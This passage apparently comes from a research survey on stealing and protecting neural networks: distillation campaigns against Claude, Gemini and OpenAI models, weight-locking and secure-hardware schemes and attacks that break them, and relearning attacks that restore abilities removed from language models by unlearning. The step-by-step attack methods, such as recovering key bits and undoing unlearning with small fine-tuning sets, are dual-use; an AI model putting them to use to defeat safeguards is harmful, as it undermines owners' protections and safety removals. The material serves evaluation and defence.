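Other American developers reported smaller episodes. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google said a single campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated September 30, describes an effort to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 such requests in two days at the peak in late July. OpenAI attributed a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but could not say whether one organization was behind all of them.

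In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI added a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names six companies, the five in the table and StepFun, and puts the total at "billions of tokens" since late 2024. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and a way to make development faster and cheaper.

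### Prompts with a purpose

These attackers wrote prompts to target specific skills instead of sending random words. In a typical prompt that Anthropic gives, the attacker tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Claude received tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same skill. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

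Some prompts may have come from real users. Infobae reports that Anthropic found Moonshot and DeepSeek passing their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests in ten days. If the company also trained on the answers, its queries were well suited to copying a chatbot, because they came from people using one for ordinary work. On the scale that Oliynyk and colleagues use to grade image attackers' data, such queries are at least problem-domain data. Premise 2, that the attacker's inputs don't come close to real ones, does not hold for a company with its own customers.

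DeepSeek reportedly also used Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A surrogate trained with such grades writes its own answers and learns which ones score well. It can improve without imitating the grader's wording, and in principle become better than the grader at writing answers. Measuring its fidelity to Claude would therefore miss most of what it gained.

Premise 3 also fails here, because the surrogates were large models that their owners had already trained on enormous collections of text. The effect of the copying is therefore hard to judge, as it was for image surrogates trained on generated pictures before the first query. The published figures cover only exchanges, users and tokens. Measuring how much a campaign transferred would require Qwen's or Kimi's scores with and without Claude's answers, and preferably the scores of a third version trained on equally many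 answers from another source. Anthropic says the accused companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but its February post contains no such comparison. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI gave no success rate and called the attempts "not necessarily successful".

The number of exchanges overstates the amount of training data, since some requests had nothing to do with distillation. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, MiniMax used Claude for internal software development, and Infobae reports that Alibaba used it to build training infrastructure. A company can gain a lot from using the target for engineering work, but this doesn't copy any part of the target into a surrogate.

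### What the accused companies reply

Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model is a copy. In July, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reported that Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, credited the model's performance to a new architecture. The same article reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked the release of K3 but accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American advisory the day after it appeared. The ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

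American officials had said that K3 was distilled from models including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a more specific argument against this from a Moonshot employee, who pointed out that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and said that nobody trains a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good reply to the claim that K3 as a whole is a copy of Fable. It is a weaker reply to the claim that Moonshot used Fable's answers at all, because fine-tuning an almost finished model on a few hundred thousand answers could fit into two weeks. It also doesn't address the millions of exchanges with older Claude models that Anthropic reports.

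The official advisory also has problems with dates and details. It says Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3, but Anthropic's September report says that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. That case may be Zhipu's, since Infobae describes Zhipu testing Fable and giving up. If so, Anthropic's report doesn't support the advisory's claim about Moonshot. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. These errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which model was used to train which, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

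The scale of the campaigns alone doesn't show whether the copied answers gave these models most of their ability or only refined it. The advisory infers from the "sheer scale" that distillation is the core of these companies' work, but billions of tokens are a small amount by the standards of pretraining. Huang spoke of making 20 trillion tokens of training data as useful as 40 trillion, and 10 billion tokens would be 0.05% of 20 trillion. A small share can still matter a great deal if it consists of worked solutions and is used late in training, as the thousand Gemini solutions were for Qwen.

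Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models may not last as developers get better at detecting distillation campaigns. Some developers also plan to make their models' answers less useful for training. A surrogate would keep what it had already learned after losing access, but the copyist would have to improve it without the original model's answers.

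## Retraining a locked or partly hidden network

Premise 4, that the attacker sees only the network's answers and never its weights, is false whenever an owner ships the network to a customer's phone, car or computer. The owner then has to make the weights useless to anyone without permission, for example by scrambling them with a secret key or keeping some of the layers inside secure hardware.

An attacker who has the weights of a locked or partly hidden network can try to repair them by further training. The repair is evidence of a weak lock only if the repaired network outperforms one trained from scratch on the same samples. Lock designers seldom report that comparison, but results from other studies can sometimes substitute for it.

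### How a key locks a network

In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) proposed HPNN, short for hardware protected neural network. The owner picks some of the neurons in the hidden layers and gives each a secret bit $K$, which is 0 or 1. The neuron's total then becomes

$$z = (-1)^{K}\,(a \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the neuron's input, $a$ holds its weights and $b$ is its bias. The owner trains the network with these bits in place, publishes the weights and stores the bits in a chip that customers cannot read. If a neuron's weighted sum is 3 and its bit is 1, the correct total is −3 and the ReLU passes on 0. A machine without the key passes on 3 instead, and many such errors together ruin the answer.

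HPNN has to be part of the training. Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, describe a lock for a network that is already finished:

1. The owner expands one master key into a separate key $k_i$ for every weight $w_i$.
2. The owner writes the weight in binary and flips each bit where the key has a 1, an operation written $\oplus$.
3. A fixed substitution table $S$, taken from the AES cipher, replaces the result with another number.

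The locked weight is $w_i' = S[w_i \oplus k_i]$, and the customer's device reverses the steps with $w_i = S^{-1}[w_i'] \oplus k_i$. For example, XORing the weight 10110010 with the key 01100110 gives 11010100, which the table $S$ turns into 01001000. The device unlocks the weights again for every query, so that no unlocked copy stays in memory for a thief to steal.

A third kind of key shuffles the data instead of the weights. In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) divide each picture into small blocks and rearrange the values in every block in the same secret order, during both training and use. A block of 2 by 2 pixels in three colors has 12 values, which can be arranged in 12!, or about 479 million, orders. In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2021) moved the shuffle inside the network,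 where a block holds at least 256 values.

### Retraining with a tenth of the data

The usual test gives the attacker the locked weights and a small part of the original training data. With 10% of the training data, an attacker can bring an HPNN-locked network to 82.4% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 78.5% on CIFAR-10, according to figures that Alam and colleagues take from the HPNN paper. When they attacked Deep-Lock in a similar way, accuracy never rose above random guessing on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10.

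The experiment shows that Deep-Lock's weights are a very bad starting point for training, which is about as much as an owner can expect from a lock. Training may have failed to recover because scrambling the bits of a weight can turn it into an enormous number. But the experiment doesn't show that an attacker with a tenth of MNIST would end up with nothing. That attacker has 6,000 labeled digits, and Stanton and colleagues trained a simple network from scratch to about 85% accuracy on only 200. The attacker would therefore have done far better to discard the locked weights and start over.

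The HPNN figures may not show much leakage either. In *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection*, Pan, Dong and colleagues (2022) scrambled every layer of a small convolutional network with a key derived from tiny manufacturing differences in the customer's chip. Retraining it on 10% of Fashion-MNIST brought it to 80.1% accuracy, close to the 82.4% for HPNN. Thorough scrambling should leave little to reuse, so the HPNN weights may have given the attacker little head start. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in their later work on breaking the lock, also cite the HPNN paper for the finding that retraining with a wrong key takes more computation than training from scratch.

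A lock can seem strong because it was tested against a weak attack. Pan and colleagues scrambled only the last layer of a digit classifier, which has 1,290 weights. After retraining with 600 images of digits, the network was 81.2% accurate, compared with 99.3% before locking. An attacker who knew which layer was scrambled could replace it and train just the new layer, which should take very few images.

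### Retraining with 100 to 1,000 samples

AprilPyone and Kiya tested their locks on CIFAR-10 with much less data. In both studies, the attacker retrained a ResNet-18 for 30 passes through the available pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Lock | With the correct key | 100 pictures | 500 pictures | 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pixels, as tested in 2020 | 94.7 | 18.6 | 34.4 | 46.5 |
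| The same lock, as tested in 2021 | 94.8 | 33.9 | 70.7 | 78.0 |
| Shuffle after the first layer | 94.8 | 18.5 | 55.4 | 69.4 |
| Shuffle after the last group of layers | 95.2 | 87.4 | 73.3 | 94.6 |

Neither study includes a new network trained on the same pictures for comparison. A rough substitute is the SimpleNet surrogate of Oliynyk and colleagues, which started from random weights and reached 48.1% with 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, labeled by a network that was right 97% of the time. Compared with that result, the same lock's weights gave the attacker no advantage in the 2020 test but about 30 points in the 2021 test, so an owner who relied on the earlier test would have badly overestimated the lock. In the 2020 attack by AprilPyone and Kiya, the attacker made up a wrong key and retrained the network to work with it. The 2021 description mentions no such key, which may explain the difference.

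The shuffle after the last group of layers failed almost completely. Everything before it still works, and only the final classifying step comes after it, so 100 pictures were enough to relearn the rest. (The drop at 500 pictures has no obvious explanation and may be an unlucky run or a misprint.) This lock also has by far the most possible keys, 2,048 factorial. But AprilPyone and Kiya found a usable key by starting from a random order, swapping two entries at a time and keeping every swap that didn't lower the accuracy, which produced a network that was 89.3% accurate. A large number of keys gives little protection if a nearly correct key works almost as well as the right one, because the attacker can improve a guess step by step.

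### Locks tied to a type of chip

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tried to do without a stored key. Their "soft" locks exploit shortcuts that only some chips support, such as pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero to save work. The owner fine-tunes the network with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(f_{p_1}) + \lambda\,\big(\epsilon - \mathcal{L}(f_{p_2})\big)^2$$

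where $f_p$ is the network with a share $p$ of its weights pruned. The first term keeps the network accurate at the permitted level $p_1$. The second pushes its loss at the forbidden level $p_2$ toward a high value $\epsilon$. One ResNet-18 locked in this way was 93% accurate on CIFAR-10 at the permitted level and 10% accurate, no better than guessing, with a quarter of its weights pruned.

The researchers then retrained locked networks to work at the forbidden pruning level. On CIFAR-100, networks locked against 50% pruning regained most of their accuracy after about five passes through the data. Those locked against 5% or 25% pruning never quite matched the accuracy of an unlocked network pruned by the same amount. For language tasks, Clifford and colleagues did compare retraining a stolen network with starting from a public one. A retrained locked BERT performed about as well as a pruned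 public BERT that learned the task from scratch, so the stolen weights gave the attacker little or no advantage.

They add that an unauthorized user may not have the training data. Their retraining test doesn't examine this argument from missing data, because it gives the attacker the data. Two of their other results suggest that the argument is weak for soft locks. Adding random noise to the weights, which involves no training, restored much of the accuracy in some setups. An attacker can also run the network in its permitted form on the wrong chip, though this roughly doubled the running time of a language model with 2.7 billion weights. They state that none of their locks provides security by itself.

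The "hard" locks of Clifford and colleagues encrypt the weights with a fingerprint of the chip, and an attacker's lack of data could matter a little here. One fingerprint, the number of clock cycles a chip needs for a long series of additions, has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. With ordinary encryption, an attacker can try them all and recognize the right one without any data, because wrongly decrypted weights have the wrong statistical distribution. Clifford and colleagues therefore transform the weights before encrypting them, so that wrong guesses produce weights that look just as plausible as the right ones. The attacker then has to test each candidate on labeled examples, but a few dozen should be enough to tell a working classifier from one that performs at chance.

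### Finding the key with random inputs

All of these retraining tests gave the attacker genuine, labeled samples, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who has only artificial inputs. In extraction, the attacker can use a working network to label noise, but a locked network gives wrong answers and can't supply those labels. Someone with no data and no access to a working copy has nothing to train on, except perhaps pictures that a public generator makes from the class names.

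A paying customer does have a working copy, inside the licensed device. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, show that this is enough to break HPNN without any training data. Their attack works through the network one layer at a time:

1. The attacker calculates an input at which a protected neuron's total is zero. The published weights are enough for this, because flipping the sign of the total doesn't move the point where it is zero.
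2. The attacker works out a direction in which this neuron's total changes and the other totals in its layer stay the same.
3. The attacker queries the device at that point and a small step to either side. The output changes only on the side where the neuron is active, which reveals the secret bit.
4. Some layers are too wide for such a direction to exist. There the attacker replaces the unknown bits with adjustable numbers between −1 and 1, and trains only these until the network matches the device's answers to random inputs.

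In the two-neuron network from the section on exact recovery, comparing the outputs at two inputs is enough to find the secret bit. The first neuron computes $x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$, which is zero at $(-1, 0)$. Moving to $(-0.7, -0.3)$ raises this total to 0.9 and leaves the other neuron's total at −3. The output rises by 2.7 if the secret bit is 0 and stays the same if it is 1.

This is the sign-finding step of exact recovery, but much easier because the attacker already knows the size of every weight. Li and colleagues report that the attack scales to large networks with complex designs, and they conclude that locks like HPNN are insecure. They also point out that they assume a weaker attacker than HPNN's designers did, whose attacker had some of the training data. The attack works only if the device returns scores or probabilities.

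### Locking a language model's accelerator

In December 2025, largely the same group proposed a lock meant to withstand such attacks. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) protects language models that run on specialized chips. A few abnormally large values inside a language model disproportionately affect its output. *LLA* selects the neurons that feed these values in one early block and mixes their outputs so that each matters about equally. The owner rearranges the stored weights to fit a secret order, and only a chip with the key puts the mixed values into that order. With 7,168 key bits, the lock adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

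The researchers tested it on four models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They let the attacker query a working copy and adjust a guessed order of the neurons by gradient descent for up to two hours. The attacker placed at most 86% of the protected neurons correctly when there were 256, and at most 38% when there were 8,192. When the researchers used HPNN's sign flips instead, the attacker found every key bit of one model.

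These tests concern the search for the key. The group argues that retraining around a wrong key can take more computation than starting from scratch, but reports no experiment. It concedes that an attacker with enough computing power might replace the locked block through distillation. In the standard model with 8 billion weights, the locked part of that block has about 134 million, less than 2% of the total, and the attacker can calculate exactly what enters it. Nonsense text might even work as queries, as it did for some of the tasks that Krishna and colleagues attacked.

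### Hiding some of the layers

Many processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Running a whole network there can make it 50 times slower, so designers put only part of the network inside and run the rest on the faster graphics chip. They assume an attacker can learn little more from the exposed part than from the network's answers.

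Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested this assumption on five published designs. Their targets were classifiers that the owner had fine-tuned from public pretrained networks, and their attack uses the same public networks:

1. The attacker works out the target's architecture and downloads a public network of the same or an equivalent design.
2. The attacker copies the exposed weights into it. The hidden layers keep their public weights.
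3. The attacker queries the device with a small set of pictures, less than 1% as many as the owner trained on, and trains the patched network on the answers. The device returns only hard labels.

The table shows how accurate the resulting surrogates were, in percent, when the target was a ResNet-18. UTKFace is a collection of face photographs.

| Part inside the secure area | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace |
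|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 90.8 |
| The last layer | 87.6 | 70.1 | 86.0 | 85.7 |
| The first four layers | 93.9 | 78.0 | 85.1 | 84.7 |
| The largest 1% of weights, and the ReLUs | 89.9 | 74.8 | 77.1 | 65.0 |
| A random fifth of the layers | 92.6 | 79.3 | 80.8 | 76.4 |
| The ReLUs, with the exposed layers scrambled | 91.6 | 78.5 | 84.4 | 89.4 |
| TEESlice | 31.4 | 10.9 | 29.2 | 52.0 |
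| The whole network | 19.9 | 15.4 | 21.7 | 45.4 |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker with fewer than 500 queries came within 2 to 8 points of the unprotected network under all five designs. Fine-tuning usually changes a pretrained network only modestly, so the public weights are a good first guess at the hidden ones. The scrambling in the last design failed for a related reason. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of the scrambled weights by comparing the scrambled layers with the public network, which requires none of the owner's data.

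Averaged over three network designs and four datasets, the surrogates were 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as those from an attack on a fully hidden network. That ratio probably exaggerates the damage, because the attack on the fully hidden network did surprisingly badly. It reached 19.9% on CIFAR-10 from a pretrained ResNet-18, whereas the pretrained ResNet-18 of Oliynyk and colleagues reached 82.6% with 1,000 hard-label queries. More pictures and different training could account for some of that gap, but hardly all of it. The surrogates' own accuracy is better evidence, and it is high enough to count against the five designs.

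It is less clear how much of that accuracy came from the queries. The main results don't include the patched network's accuracy before the first query, which may already have been fairly good. If it was, even an attacker with no pictures could have used the network. The patched network and the target also share most of their weights from the start, much like the student and teacher in subliminal learning, so noise might work as queries if the device returned probabilities. If only the last layer is hidden, an attacker could use the probabilities to solve for it directly. Returning hard labels is therefore an important part of these designs.

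Hiding more of the network can make the attack no more effective than it is against a fully hidden one, but the owner would have to move an average of 82% to 95% of the computation into the secure area, depending on the design. The necessary share also varied unpredictably between networks and datasets, so an owner could find it only by attacking each network.

### Training only what stays hidden

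Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to the order of the work. The owners had first trained every layer on private data and then decided what to hide, so the exposed layers had already learned from the private data. TEESlice, their own design, reverses the order:

1. The owner takes a public pretrained network and leaves its weights as they are.
2. The owner adds small private "slices" that connect nearby layers, each about 18 times smaller than the layer it accompanies, and trains only these.
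3. The owner repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the others, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original network's.
4. On the customer's device, the slices and the ReLUs run in the secure area, and the graphics chip does the heavy arithmetic of the public layers.

The graphics chip still must not see the values that pass between the layers, because they depend on the slices. The secure area therefore adds a secret random number $r$ to each value $h$ before sending it out. The public layers are linear, so the secure area can remove the effect afterward:

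$$g(h) = g(h + r) - g(r)$$

If the layer multiplies by 3 and the value is 20, the secure area might send 77, get back 231 and subtract 3 × 57 to obtain 60. (In practice it works with remainders after division by a large prime, so that the masked value gives nothing away.)

Surrogates of TEESlice networks were on average 1.23 times as accurate as those of fully hidden networks. In another test, on CIFAR-100 with up to 30,000 queries, the difference between the two was not statistically significant. About 5% of the computation took place in the secure area. A desktop computer running a CIFAR-10 network processed 64 pictures per second with TEESlice, compared with 8 when the whole network ran in the secure area and 289 with no protection. The network's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.7%.

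TEESlice essentially restores premise 4, because all the weights the attacker can read were already public. It cannot do more than that, so an attacker with many real images can still extract the network from its outputs, just as if it ran on a remote server.

The approach suits language models because owners often adapt them with LoRA, whose small added matrices can stay in the secure area. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, reports that hiding such additions protects a language model as well as hiding the whole model does. An owner who has trained every weight on private text would have to start again from a public model to use this method.

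### Recovering data from the weights

An attacker who has the weights but no data might try to extract the data from them. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which store the average and variance of each internal value over the training pictures. DeepInversion (Yin et al., 2020) uses these statistics to make artificial pictures. It starts from noise and changes the pixels until the network assigns the picture to a chosen class and the internal averages and variances match the stored ones.

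The method needs a working network, and an attacker who has a complete one doesn't need to rebuild it. In a locked network, the class predictions are meaningless. But if the lock leaves the stored statistics readable, the attacker might be able to use them to check whether a guessed key makes the internal values look normal, without any labeled pictures. In a partly hidden network, the attacker could apply the method to the exposed layers and use public weights for the rest. Both ideas are conjectures, but they give an owner reason to hide the statistics along with the weights.

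A more ambitious attack tries to recover the actual training samples. Haim and colleagues did this in 2022 for small classifiers with two classes. They relied on a theorem about ReLU networks that have trained for a long time. Up to scale, the weights $\theta$ of such a network approach a sum of contributions from the training examples,

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

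where $\Phi$ is the network's score, $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the class of example $x_i$, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight that is never negative. The attacker knows $\theta$ and searches for examples that make the equation true.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove that for two-layer networks the equation has many solutions. For example, a training example at $(2, 1)$ with $\lambda = 1$ can be replaced by two at $(2, 3)$ and $(2, -1)$, each with $\lambda = 0.5$. The two together contribute the same as the original because their average is the original point, provided all three have the same class and activate the same neurons. The attacker can't tell from the weights which set is real. If the training data don't vary in every direction, some false solutions are arbitrarily far from the real data. For instance, if a corner pixel is black in every training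 picture, the network gives it no weight, so a reconstruction can assign it any brightness.

Their experiments agree with the proof. They trained a network on 500 artificial points and ran the attack from different starting positions. Every run satisfied the equation about equally well, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting position moved away from the region of the real data. In a test on CIFAR pictures, they added a constant, unknown to the attacker, to all pixel values before training. With a shift of 0.5, half the normal brightness range, the attack recovered only vague resemblances to a few training pictures. With a shift of 5, it recovered nothing recognizable.

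Most attackers know more than the network's weights. Anyone who steals an image classifier can guess that its inputs were pictures with ordinary pixel values, and Haim and colleagues used that knowledge. Refael and colleagues deliberately leave it out, so their proof shows that weights alone don't identify the training data, but it doesn't show that an attacker with a reasonable guess will fail.

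The proof also protects the people in the training data more than the network. An attacker trying to repair a network does not need the genuine samples if false ones would train it equally well, and every false solution fits the same weights. The greater obstacle is that the equation holds for the original trained weights, which a well-designed lock never reveals.

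## Restoring an ability that was removed from a network

Unlike a locked network, which is useless without its key, an unlearned network still works on everything except what its owner removed. Anyone who downloads it can train it further. How much of the removed content an attacker must supply to restore the ability depends on whether unlearning deleted that content from the weights or only kept it out of the network's answers.

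Unlearning usually starts by dividing the data into a forget set of content to remove and a retain set of content to keep. The ideal result is the network the owner would have got by training from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large language model costs too much, so owners alter the finished network instead. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training by changing the weights to increase the loss on the forget set. Another method, RMU, pushes the network's internal values for text in the forget set toward a random direction.

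### Why a low score proves little

An owner could stop an image classifier from ever answering "cat" by subtracting 1,000 from its score for that label. Every layer that detects whiskers and fur would be unchanged, and an attacker could undo the subtraction without any pictures. Real methods change far more weights, but Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, point out that a small change to the final scores can similarly destroy accuracy while the deeper layers stay nearly the same.

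A network that behaves as if it never learned an ability can still relearn it quickly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a comparison model on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until it gave almost the same probabilities as the English-only model on text in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third network, trained from random weights to match the English-only model's probabilities, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The result was the same for multiplication and division in models that kept addition and subtraction.

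Owners also mean different things by removal. Ataee and Triantafillou (*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, 2026) distinguish removing the influence of particular records from removing a whole ability. A model that never saw one article about a virus may still answer questions about the virus from other articles, so a correct answer doesn't always mean unlearning failed. They compared 12 unlearning methods on up to four language models and found that methods with similar forgetting scores can change a model's internals very differently. They add that even a large internal change doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

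### Removed, retained and unrelated data

Xu and colleagues made the most direct test of whether an attacker needs the removed data. They used gradient ascent to remove scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, a public language model with 6 billion weights, in 100 successive requests. Accuracy on the removed content fell from 78.9% to zero. They then fine-tuned the model on the removed data (the forget set), on retained data or on unrelated general text. The table gives the accuracy the model regained on the removed content and the amount of fine-tuning data as a percentage of the forget set's size.

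| Amount of data | Removed data | Retained data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated data worked, but roughly matching the effect of a tenth of the removed data took ten times as much unrelated data.

The result is less alarming than it looks because the unlearning had badly damaged the whole model. In a run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on retained content fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the model could no longer solve any of a set of school math problems. Such a model has probably lost much of its general language ability, which training on almost any text can help restore. The test also does not include a comparison with a model that never saw the removed content. That model would still score above zero because abstracts and code follow familiar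 patterns, so some of the 65.7% may reflect general skill.

Xu and colleagues also tried a more precise unlearning method, which changes only the most influential weights and left most of the accuracy on retained content intact. When they then fine-tuned three models on unrelated text, the training restored much less of the removed ability.

| Model | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After training on unrelated data |
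|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 78.9% | 27.8% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3% | 48.5% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.4% | 42.6% | 49.8% |

In a similar run on Yi-6B, retraining on half of the retain set raised accuracy from 37.8% to 46.9%. The researchers call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but in these tests they did not retrain on the removed data, a tenth of which had been enough to restore the content in their main experiments. The tests show that unrelated data was not enough to restore the content, but they do not show that the content was gone. Forgetting survived retraining on the full forget set only after much harsher unlearning, which ruined the model. After one such attempt, Yi-6B regained 2.1% accuracy on the removed content and 1.8% on the retained content.

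An attacker can sometimes restore unlearned knowledge without any data. Ataee and Triantafillou cite earlier work that did this just by quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits. Xu and colleagues tried quantization on the collapsed Yi-6B, along with rephrased questions, a jailbreak prompt and five examples from the forget set placed in the prompt. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03%, while retraining on the removed data brought it back to 78.2%.

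### How closely the text must relate

"Unrelated" covers a wide range of text. For the BLUR benchmark, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) prepared three grades of retraining text for each removed subject. None of the texts contained the answers to the test questions. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, the closest text was about Harry Potter himself, the next was about wizards and magic in general, and the last was 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler. The table shows how much of the original model's answers, in percent, reappeared after retraining on each grade of text, for models that had unlearned by gradient ascent.

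| Removed subject | After unlearning | Closely related text | Loosely related text | Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 29.1 | 49.1 | 34.8 | 29.2 |
| Hazardous science | 12.2 | 31.0 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| Famous people | 18.3 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 15.8 |

Related text clearly helped most on the first two subjects. Lorem Ipsum barely changed the Harry Potter score and worsened the answers about famous people, although Hu and colleagues write that every kind of text improved the score. Unlearning done with another method, SCRUB, was easier to reverse. Lorem Ipsum alone raised the Harry Potter score after SCRUB from 18.3 to 30.0.

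The famous-people result is odd because the loosely related text, which was about car brands, worked nearly as well as text about movies and celebrities. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* offers a possible explanation. It attributes such recovery to syntax, the form of the sentences. A sentence that gives the founding year of a car company has much the same form as one that gives an actor's year of birth. If this is right, an owner can't tell from a text's subject how likely it is to restore the removed ability.

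These scores count matching words, not correct facts. After gradient ascent on hazardous science, the model's answers were largely gibberish. The original model's perplexity on those answers, a measure of how badly it predicts them, was 229, compared with 1.5 on its own answers. Some of the improvement on that subject may therefore come from the model writing more normal English.

### Five pictures of a forgotten class

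For image classifiers, a handful of genuine examples can be enough. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, describe the Prototypical Relearning Attack, which doesn't train the network at all:

1. The attacker runs five pictures of the forgotten class through the unlearned network and records the list of numbers that reaches the last layer for each.
2. The attacker averages the five lists and scales the result to length 1. This average is the prototype of the class.
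3. The attacker mixes the prototype into the last layer's weights for that class, in a proportion that costs the other classes no more than one percentage point of accuracy.

The attack works if the earlier layers still produce similar numbers for all pictures of the class, so that the average for five pictures represents the rest. Ha and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 after removing one class of CIFAR-10 or ten classes of CIFAR-100. They also attacked a network that had never trained on those classes, a comparison missing from the language-model tests above. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten classes after the attack.

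| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the classes | 58.7% | 44.6% |
| Unlearned with Boundary Expand | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Unlearned with DELETE | 83.8% | 31.7% |
| Unlearned with UNSC | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Unlearned with Fisher | 23.9% | 96.7% |
| Unlearned with Spotter | 0.2% | 3.0% |

With five pictures, the comparison network, which had never seen the class, reached 58.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, because features it had learned from other animals and vehicles also describe the missing class. DELETE reached 83.8%, so only the difference of about 25 points is evidence of leftover knowledge, and on CIFAR-100 it did worse than the comparison network. Boundary Expand clearly left the knowledge in place. It moves the forgotten pictures into an extra dummy class, which changes little in the earlier layers. The test pictures came from the original training set, so part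 of the recovery may be memory of those pictures.

Ha and colleagues designed Spotter to defend against this attack. It scatters the internal values for the forgotten class so that their average represents nothing. Its score of 0.2% is far below that of a network that never saw the class, so Spotter does more than return the network to an untrained state. The score is little evidence of how well Spotter would resist an attacker who has more pictures and retrains the earlier layers too.

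### Dominant and minor components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation, based on the model's internal values, for why so little training undoes so much unlearning. For each token, a layer produces a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space of many dimensions. Over many texts, these points spread widely in a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly in the others, called minor components. Xiao, Xu and colleagues suggest that the dominant components reflect features many texts share, such as topic and grammar, and that the minor ones reflect details of single texts.

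They measured how far unlearning moved the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B along each direction and how much of that movement retraining reversed. If $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the values in the original, unlearned and retrained models, the recovery along direction $v_k$ is

$$R_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k}$$

If unlearning moves a value from 10 to 2 and retraining brings it back to 9, retraining has reversed 7/8, or 87.5%, of the change. The researchers found that unlearning mostly moved values along the dominant directions, where retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change. Retraining reversed a much smaller share along the minor directions.

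Their theory predicts this difference. After $T$ steps of retraining,

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread along direction $k$, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the training setup. In words, each step reverses a fixed share of the change that remains, and a direction with a larger variance has a larger share reversed. Suppose $c$ is 1, a dominant direction has a variance of 1 and a minor one has a variance of 0.001. After three steps, the recovery is $1 - e^{-3}$, or 95%, along the dominant direction and $1 - e^{-0.003}$, or 0.3%, along the minor one. The minor direction needs about 3,000 steps to reach 95%.

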